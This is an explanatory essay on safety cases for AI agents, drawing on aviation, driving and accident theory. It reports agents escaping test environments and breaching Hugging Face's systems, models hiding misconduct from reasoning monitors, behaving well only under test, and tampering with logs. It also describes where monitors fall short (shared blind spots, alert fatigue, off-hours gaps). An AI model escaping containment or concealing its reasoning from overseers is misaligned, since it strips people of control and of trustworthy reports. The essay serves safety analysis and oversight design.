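Commercial aviation shows that organisations under constant cost pressure can avoid drifting towards disaster. According to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), passengers' risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better aircraft, navigation and training all contributed, so reporting and regulation can't explain the whole improvement. But airlines did not use up every gain in safety by taking more risks.

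One of the aviation industry's methods is to collect warnings before accidents happen. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

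The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots could report mistakes without telling the regulator, which might punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. But they let others learn from a near miss that would otherwise have looked like an ordinary safe flight.

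Regulators can also force a company to restore a margin, since they can ground an aircraft whatever the cost to its maker, but this depends on their independence from the company. The US regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after its second fatal crash in five months. The two crashes killed 346 people.

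AI developers have few equivalents so far. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams would struggle to report a near miss even if they had somewhere to send it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name a role that can approve a temporary deployment before an audit, but none that can withdraw it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that developers answer, without AI assistance, independent auditors' questions about the code they have approved, and that a company halt any release that depends on code its staff cannot explain.

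## Detecting a departure and restoring tested conditions

A company can write down the conditions its safety case depends on, check them while the system is in use, and prepare a response in case one fails. It then does not have to assume that tested conditions will last. This is the main reply to the objections about feedback, searching agents and drifting organisations. The safety case still relies on a prediction that staff will notice a departure and correct it before the margin runs out, but the company can test this prediction before release by causing a departure on purpose and timing the response.

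### From a condition to a fallback

For the coding company, a plan might have five steps:

1. State the condition. Reviewers must miss no more than one harmful change in 50.
2. Choose an indicator that staff can measure. The company goes on planting faults after the trial ends, and counts how many get past the reviewers.
3. Set a trip level, the reading at which someone has to act.
4. Name who acts. One engineer on each shift can suspend the agent without asking a manager.
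5. Fall back to a state already shown to be safe. The agent stops, and engineers write the code themselves, as they did before the company bought it.

Choosing the trip level involves a compromise between late alarms and false ones. Suppose the company plants 100 faults a week and considers acting after either two or three misses:

| True miss rate | Chance of an alarm in a week if two misses trigger it | Chance if three misses trigger it |
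|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as in the trial | 9% | 1.4% |
| 2%, the company's limit | 60% | 32% |
| 4%, twice the limit | 91% | 77% |

With a trip level of two, the company would suspend a good agent about once every 11 weeks. With three, false alarms would come only about every 16 months, but if the miss rate rose to the limit, the company would take three weeks on average to notice. Planting more faults would improve both figures but would give the reviewers more work.

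Workload is a faster indicator because the company can count changes as they arrive and act at 25 a day without waiting for anyone to miss a fault. But workload is only one cause of missed faults, so the company also needs the planted faults to detect reviewers who have grown careless even at 20 changes a day.

### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan and colleagues applied this approach to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed connecting the claims in a safety case to indicators that the developer keeps measuring. When a reading changes, the developer can see which claims depend on it and review those without rebuilding the whole argument.

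Lee and colleagues build on this work. In their proposal, the developer's software would update a versioned safety case after each round of testing or monitoring. A government body or accredited reviewer would check whether the controls still worked, and a registry would store approved versions so that auditors could trace what had changed.

Parts of this already exist in practice. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Whenever a job requests output from a model, a central service called Control Room checks the job's identification number. If a researcher or monitoring system ends the job, the service refuses further requests. OpenAI can therefore link a running agent to its safety case, but a person or monitoring system still has to notice when the safety case no longer holds.

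OpenAI also restored limited access to the long-running model that it had paused after incidents in internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI built new tests from them and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

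How often to repeat the assessment depends on how quickly the system changes, since quarterly reviews would miss changes that happen within an afternoon. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. An agent can acquire new capabilities during a long task, and Alabi wants each such change to prompt a reassessment of what the agent can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

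### How fast a response has to be

Detection, decision and action must together take less time than the margin lasts. Suppose a deviation doubles every T minutes, and the system fails when the deviation reaches m times its size at detection. The time remaining after detection is

T × log₂(m)

If the deviation doubles every 10 minutes and m is 8, it takes three doublings, or 30 minutes, to reach eight times its detected size. The staff have those 30 minutes to decide and act. If the monitor had detected the deviation 10 minutes later, it would already have doubled, m would be 4, and only 20 minutes would remain.

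A company that knows how quickly its staff can respond can use the same reasoning to set the trip level. If the whole response takes R minutes after the deviation crosses the trip level, the deviation grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) in the meantime. The trip level therefore has to be below the failure point divided by that factor:

| Time to respond | Trip level if the deviation doubles every 10 minutes | Trip level if it doubles every 5 minutes |
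|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1/2 of the failure point | 1/4 |
| 20 minutes | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 30 minutes | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 60 minutes | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

The trip level also has to be above the system's ordinary variation, or alarms will sound constantly. If the indicator normally varies by up to 1/20 of the failure point and deviations double every 10 minutes, the company has about 43 minutes to respond after an alarm, and a slower team cannot gain time by lowering the trip level without causing constant false alarms.

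As with safety buffers, a company that wants twice as much time to respond has to square the margin, which here means raising it from 8 to 64. Speeding up the response is usually easier.

A good response can contain a loop with a gain above one, which no margin can do alone. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.1, the system failed in the fifth round. A company that checks after every round and acts at a deviation of 2 would get its warning in the second round, which leaves time to reset the conditions. It would need to know only that the loop was slow compared with its own response, not the exact gain.

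The calculation assumes that deviations grow steadily. But a lake close to its tipping point can change state after one storm, and an agent can cross a boundary in one step. In such cases, the company needs an indicator that shows a change earlier in the chain of events. For example, it could monitor for an agent breaking out of a test environment, since the agent may still need hours to find and enter someone else's systems.

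### OpenAI's detection times

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. Simple classifiers first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Another AI model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. For training runs of the most advanced models, monitoring skips the classifiers.

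To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In a live case in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the training run was still under way at that point.

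Stopping a job is now quick as well. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the service halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to stop the job. If a deviation doubled every 10 minutes, it would use up an eightfold margin in 30 minutes. Allowing three minutes to start a review and 35 seconds to stop the job, the reviewer would have about 26 minutes to decide.

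OpenAI reported these figures itself, and no independent check has been published. The replay also tested a known incident, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after learning what happened in it. Even if the replay and the September case are treated as independent trials, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a monitor that misses up to 78% of incidents, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts but did not publish detection rates for these.

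The replay shows when a monitor would have sent an alert, but the real incident depended on how people responded to the signs they had. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach began on 11 July, an internal team had noticed that models under test had reached the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Because people did not act for weeks, a monitor that took 30 minutes instead of a day to send an alert would have made little difference.

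False alarms are one reason people do not act on alerts. Suppose a monitor examines a million sessions, of which 100 contain a real departure. If it catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alert in 11 is real. Someone who has responded to ten false alerts may be slower to respond to the next alert.

OpenAI has limited its alerts for this reason. Only alerts from advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people during working hours, and alerts from its internal coding agents do not page anyone. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. Because 11 July was a Saturday, an alert about such an evaluation that waited until Monday would have come too late to prevent that work.

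An automatic stop would reduce this dependence on people's working hours. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would halt a process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. At the end of October, the company was still working on such a safeguard, although some critical alerts could already pause a job automatically. Under this approach, the process stops unless a person can justify continuing, so any false alarm that nobody clears in time interrupts legitimate work.

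### Automated driving and its design domain

Automated driving has a well-developed version of the validity condition. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A developer might limit its cars to certain streets in one city and exclude heavy snow.

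The developer also has to plan for when a car reaches the edge of this domain or develops a fault. At SAE's level 3 of automation, the system signals a person in the car to take over. UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time, so the system has to detect the problem well in advance. At level 4, the car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without relying on a person, usually by stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

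A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strained a fallback of this kind. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service there. The company later said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation of their reading of the situation from a remote worker, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

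Each car therefore faced a problem it could usually solve, and the fallback for the remaining cases worked as long as those cases were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 10 hours, and remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. The staff receive about 100 requests an hour, so they have a margin of three. If a power cut makes every car ask once every half hour, 2,000 requests arrive each hour. After 10 minutes, about 280 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost an hour.

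The margin of three was sound for requests that arise independently, but a power cut affects all the cars at once. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It also planned to send its cars information about power cuts directly, so that they would need confirmation less often. Any company that relies on people to handle exceptions should also treat those people's capacity as a validity condition and test it with many simultaneous requests.

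The coding company could face the same problem if a faulty update triggered alerts from all its agents on the same morning. A drill with a single agent would show how quickly an engineer can investigate one alert, but not what happens when the same engineer receives 50.

### RobotCorp's three timing problems

The draft safety case by Barrett and colleagues for a coding agent at RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, includes a plan to take the agent down if staff confirm that it is scheming. Barrett and colleagues raise three objections to this plan, all about time.

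The first is that detection and take-down may be too slow. While staff investigate, harmful code could enter the product, and perhaps reach a robot. Barrett and colleagues address this by checking code before it is merged, so that a slow check delays the code's release rather than the response to harm. Some problems will still emerge only after the merge, for instance when an analysis of many small changes reveals that they work together as an exploit. RobotCorp would then suspend the agent, trace everything it had contributed since the last verified version, and remove all of it from every build until staff had checked it again.

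The agent may also become more capable while the claim stands, so a safety case that was sound on the first day of its three-month term may not cover the agent RobotCorp is using in the second month. The rule that a new configuration may only propose code until it passes fresh tests addresses this problem. Barrett and colleagues describe the three months as a period in which the company keeps the claim current rather than assuming that nothing changes. They compare this with ISO 26262 and UL 4600, established standards for road vehicles and autonomous products, which impose a similar duty when a manufacturer modifies a system.

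However, the rule applies only when the model, the software around it or its permissions change. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could become more capable without any of these changing, by accumulating notes and growing familiar with the code and its reviewers. To notice this, the company would need a trigger based on what the agent can do, such as repeating the tests every two weeks.

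Code that has already shipped is the hardest problem, because suspending the agent doesn't change the robots customers have bought, and the safety case covers harm over the robots' whole working lives. RobotCorp would audit every shipped version that contained the agent's work and recall products if necessary. It also relies on physical limits in the robots, which are meant to prevent injury even if the code is bad. Barrett and colleagues accept that some harmful code might get past these measures, and record this as a remaining risk.

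Their answers are plausible, but nobody has tried them. The draft calls for an exercise in which RobotCorp triggers a real alarm, times the suspension, checks whether the quarantine catches everything it should, and records how often false alarms occur. One team member, writing from the viewpoint of the manager who would approve further investment, described the timing parts of the case as "read, but untested/unverified". Running the exercise would matter more for the decision than describing the plan in more detail.

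### What monitoring cannot repair

A monitor can miss a departure in something nobody measures. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on the evaluation in which agents began the Hugging Face incident. It has since extended them to all evaluations of its most capable models. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that its first classifiers do not flag to the next layer of review, in case they missed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Random checks help with unknown problems, provided the next reviewer can recognise them.

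Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. If developers lower a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct but leave it out of its reasoning. OpenAI says it has observed this, so when a monitor flags something in training, it keeps the example and leaves the reward unchanged. This removes one incentive for concealment, but it means that training sometimes rewards the behaviour the monitor caught. OpenAI also reports that its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, so the absence of flags may become weaker evidence of good behaviour with each generation.

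An AI company's customers have less protection than its own researchers. OpenAI's version for outside users can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff for review. The coding company would need its own person to receive the alert and decide what to do.

An alarm is useful against irreversible harm only if it comes before the harm. Once an agent has published a customer's private records, suspending it 35 seconds later does not make them private again. The company would do better to hold such actions until someone approves them, as RobotCorp does with merging code. This is slower and works only for actions for which the company has thought to require approval.

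The fallback may also no longer be safe when the company needs it. When Control Room fails, it blocks all model requests, which is sensible for research but could be dangerous if a hospital depended on the model's answers. One driverless car stopped in a quiet street endangers few people, but hundreds of stopped cars can block an ambulance. After the September escape, OpenAI changed the tested environment before resuming. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack them. The attacks revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, so the stronger containment also needed repairs.

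The coding company's fallback is to have engineers write the code themselves. That was safe when they did it every day. After two years with the agent, some of them may have left, others may be out of practice, and much of the code may be unfamiliar to everyone. The company could keep the fallback usable by having its engineers work without the agent for one week each quarter. That would noticeably reduce output, and a manager under pressure to save money might well cancel those weeks first.

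## Whether feedback makes the assumption unreliable

Monitoring and fallbacks depend on people whose behaviour can also change, such as the manager who might cancel the practice weeks. Experts disagree about whether any safety case can allow for this, and their disagreements concern different steps of the argument. Step 1 is the margin found in the tests, step 2 is the prediction that deployment will stay within it, and step 3 is the assumption that the system behaves the same way just outside the tested regime. Step 4, the conclusion that the deployed system is safe, follows from the other three.

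### Putting people inside the safety case

Many safety engineers think that a safety case can cover people's responses to a system, as long as staff keep it up to date and it describes the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for this ("BIG" stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). In the template, claims about the AI model support claims about the wider system, which includes staffing, monitoring and human oversight. The claims about the wider system support ethical claims, for example that no group bears the risks without sharing the benefits.

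The template requires one argument that the system is safe within its defined operating context and another that it is safe outside it. A developer who follows the template accepts step 1 but relies less on step 2, because the developer must also explain what limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. The coding company would have to argue both that its reviewers can cope with 20 changes a day and that something else prevents harm if they receive 70.

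Engineers can find some social effects before deployment by studying how people already work. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intensive care, where nurses are officially supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, nurses may give the drug first, on the understanding that the doctor will write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription could take away that flexibility. Engineers can use such a study to identify habits that a new system would disturb, but they can't use it to predict what new habits will form around the system after release.

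Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for AI by comparing AI systems with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has established step 1 but has little support for steps 2 and 3. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an earlier paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that a more capable system may need a safer organisation around it. Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

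The main weakness of this position is the lack of good evidence that safety cases work, which Habli and colleagues acknowledge. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people already believe. A safety case for an AI system could fail in the same way if the people preparing it took a long run without incidents as proof that the tested conditions still held.

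### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents occur when a system fails to enforce constraints on its own behaviour, which can happen even if every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs probably jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. More reliable sensors or stronger legs would not have prevented this, because neither had broken.

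Leveson developed STPA, one of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues later applied to AI developers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "harmful code must not reach customers".
2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what controls each process, what actions they can take and what feedback they receive.
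3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

At the coding company, one control action is to suspend the agent. In the third stage, analysts would consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Reviewers miss too many faults, but the engineer on shift leaves the agent running |
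| Taking it causes a hazard | The engineer suspends the agent halfway through a security repair, which leaves the product exposed |
| It comes at the wrong time | The engineer suspends the agent after faulty code has reached customers |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause |

In the fourth stage, the analysts might find that the engineer acts late because the count of missed faults arrives only once a week, or because managers have criticised engineers for earlier false alarms. If they tested the agent, the reviewers and the alarm separately, they would miss both causes.

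On this view, steps 2 and 3 are conditions that an organisation has to enforce, and a safety margin cannot replace that enforcement. The workload stays near 20 changes a day only if somebody can see it rising, understands what that means and has the authority to stop it. *Engineering a Safer World*, a Future of Life Foundation member's essay on Leveson's book of the same name, adds that AI agents can act on the people and systems that are supposed to control them. An agent that tampered with its own logs would deprive its operators of feedback. The essay also quotes Leveson's warning that safety standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology.

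Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems engineers would otherwise miss. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to Google, they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the pilot concerned reliability rather than injuries or misbehaving agents. STPA also examines only what is in the diagram from its second stage, so it will miss the link from faster approvals to heavier workloads if nobody draws it.

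### Doubts about advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers can make a strong enough case for advanced AI in the time available. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance that leading AI companies would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases at under 20%. The estimate has three conditions:

- The systems in question are the first that can outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.
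- Companies build and use these systems within four years.
- A high-assurance case shows that existential risk, such as human extinction, is very low. Greenblatt suggests a limit of about 0.25% over a company's lifetime.

The estimate therefore doesn't apply to a coding company that wants to keep missed faults below 2%. Greenblatt thinks safety cases with a 5% limit are more feasible, though still difficult.

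One of Greenblatt's reasons is security. A company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, even if those states made the theft a top priority. Another is scheming, which he thinks present tests are unlikely to rule out. If the evidence were unusually favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate that a model was scheming to about 3%. The company would still need other evidence to reduce the risk about twelvefold, to 0.25%. Greenblatt also distinguishes between being safe and knowing it. There might be an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, yet the company might have no way to find out whether it is.

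Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, questions the comparison with other industries. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers can understand and test each one, so the main difficulty is complexity. He expects an AI system to be a fairly simple arrangement around a model that nobody understands and that may work against its operators. Other researchers replied that this is a gap in present knowledge, which research may close. Shlegeris conceded that a safety case would not have to treat a model as an adversary if its developers could show that it wasn't one.

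Both arguments bear mainly on step 3. Greenblatt and Shlegeris can accept that a model did little harm in its tests and that its workload will hardly change. But if the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, its behaviour may change as soon as real use begins, and a margin in workload or computing power gives no protection against that. This objection doesn't depend on amplifying feedback, and it applies much less to a model too weak to scheme.

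In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledges part of the difficulty. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard for them to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If each more capable model behaves in new ways, evidence about one model gives weaker support for step 3 in the next. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that following all of the guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

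*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, but this does not show that they meet Greenblatt's standard. Mylius, who cites Greenblatt's argument, thinks careful hazard analysis would still be useful if developers went ahead without high-assurance cases, because it would give them a more accurate idea of the risks they were taking.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

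In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more generally that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little chance to intervene. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design of the system, not that they are frequent.

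His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was minor by itself. Perrow could accept step 1 for such a plant, but he would deny that tests can establish step 3, because nobody thought to test the dangerous combinations.

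In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to defy this theory, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American carriers. Crews trained constantly, several people watched each critical task, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger. Perrow had argued that complexity requires people on the spot to make decisions, while tight coupling requires control from the centre, and that no organisation can do both well. The carriers appeared to do both by shifting authority to whoever had the relevant expertise when work became intense.

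Neither side chose its cases at random. Perrow worked largely from accidents, whereas the Berkeley group picked organisations with good safety records. Scott Sagan tried to test the two views more fairly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of the control of American nuclear weapons. The weapons had never exploded by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability view, but Sagan found many close calls.

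During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which signalled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow overall, although high-reliability researchers would also hope to see quick responses like the officer's.

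Commercial aviation is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's theory. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since the 1970s. This is compatible with his claim that some accidents will always happen, but a safety case needs an accident rate, and his claim doesn't give one. Because it allows for any rate above zero, it can't show that a limit of 1 in 10,000 can't be met.

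Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Leveson (2004) argued that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, for example by keeping aircraft well apart. The coding company can similarly hold every change for a day before release, which gives its staff time to notice a problem. They would have almost no time if the agent sent code straight to robots at work. Developers can therefore choose to some extent whether Perrow's conditions apply to them.

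The findings on high-reliability organisations may be hard to apply to AI. Aircraft carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times, but AI developers replace their models every few months. A team that has learned how one model tends to fail may have to relearn this for the next.

### Whether monitors only enlarge the system

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, has called for AI companies to have layers of redundancy like those of nuclear power plants and busy airports, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Perrow would object that every added safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, for example, the designers added metal plates at a late stage as a safety feature. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel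 melted.

Safeguards for AI can also create new risks. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer uses human ratings to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Training on those ratings can make the model more sycophantic, and someone has to decide whether to accept that.

Whether a monitor helps depends on how dangerous the system was without it. If p is the yearly chance of serious harm without the monitor, m the share of cases the monitor misses and c the chance that the monitor itself causes serious harm, the total risk is roughly

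pm + c

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of cases and has a 0.1% chance a year of causing harm itself, perhaps by stopping the agent at a bad moment. If the yearly risk without the monitor was 1%, adding it cuts the total to 0.2%. If the risk was already only 0.05%, the monitor doubles it to about 0.1%. Perrow's objection is therefore strongest for systems that are already very safe, and few current AI agents have a record that would place them among those systems.

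Two other effects can reduce the benefit. The monitor may share a blind spot with the agent, for instance because both use the same model. If the monitor can never detect 20% of the harmful cases and misses 10% of the rest, the total risk in the first example is 0.38%. Managers may also trust the monitor and give the agent more dangerous work. If exposure to harm increased ninefold, the risk would return to the original 1%.

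A monitor enlarges the system, but it can reduce what a developer has to prove. Habli and colleagues describe a drone with an AI component that keeps it stable in flight. A simple monitor can block any command that would change the drone's direction too sharply, so engineers may not need to show that the AI never issues such a command. Checking a number against a limit is much easier than understanding a neural network. This advantage disappears when the monitor's task is as hard as the agent's. Habli and colleagues note that an image classifier is hard to assess at runtime because no correct answer is available to compare with its output. A monitor that looks for subtle sabotage in code has much the same difficulty.

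### Whether an unknown loop defeats every safety case

The broadest objection is that nobody can prove a list of feedback loops is complete. A loop with a gain of one or more can use up any margin, so an unforeseen loop, like the one on the Millennium Bridge, could invalidate an otherwise sound safety case.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a similar surprise in aviation. It shared much of its design with aircraft that had flown for decades, but it had new software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In both fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong, and the software pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

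The mere possibility of an unknown feedback loop can't be enough to reject the assumption, because the same objection would rule out all aircraft, bridges and medicines. Anthropic, in its 2024 sketches of AI safety cases, says that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound, unlike a guarantee, can allow for unknown loops, provided that the evidence for it covers surprises as well as the hazards that engineers have listed.

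Experience with similar systems can provide such evidence, because it includes harm from every cause, even causes nobody has identified. Airlines have records of many millions of flights. But if 30 comparable companies had each used a coding agent for a year without serious harm, the yearly chance of serious harm could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. That might be acceptable if the worst outcome were a week of repairs, but not if people could die. The 737 MAX also shows that experience with similar systems may prove little about a new feature that changes how people and software interact.

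Limits on the outcome are often more useful because they do not depend on identifying the loop. The physical limits on RobotCorp's robots, for example, are meant to work whatever feedback produced the faulty code. A coding agent without access to customers' records cannot publish them, as long as the restriction holds. But such limits only work for harms that someone has thought to restrict, and a capable agent may look for a way around them.

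The safety case template by Habli and colleagues marks the claim that engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios as needing a separate argument for confidence in it. A reviewer can then see how the developer searched for hazards and who checked the results. This makes it harder for a developer to treat an incomplete list of hazards as complete, though it doesn't reveal unknown feedback loops.

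### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Further research could show whether faster approvals lead managers to send more work, how often capable models scheme, or how many sabotage attempts a monitor catches. Others would remain even if everyone had the same evidence, because they concern who has to prove what.

In the version of the coding company's trial with 200 planted faults, the measured miss rate was well below the 2% limit, but its upper bound was slightly above the limit. This result doesn't show that the review process is safe or that it is unsafe. The company and a critic can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about deployment if they differ on who has the burden of proof.

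How much proof to require depends partly on the stakes. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows whoever is responsible for the risk to stop reducing it when the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is difficult to apply to existential risk. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the end of humanity is treated as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. Almost any expense would then seem justified, and the calculation could no longer be used to distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one.

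The consequences of the developer holding back also matter. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company should often continue even without a high-assurance case, because less careful competitors would continue anyway and the company could use its own systems to reduce the danger from theirs. He also expects few companies would accept a pause of many years. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to pause some training and hold back a model show that a company will sometimes accept a shorter delay, but they don't test his prediction about a long one.

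OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared standards would weaken the argument that a cautious company only loses ground to its rivals. Somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's training guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would ideally give the board and technical staff a veto as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

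Another reason to put the burden of proof for claims about feedback on the developer is that the developer can test them, while an outside critic usually can't. The coding company can vary its reviewers' workload and measure how managers respond. If critics had to prove that a dangerous loop existed, the company could protect its safety case by not running the experiment.
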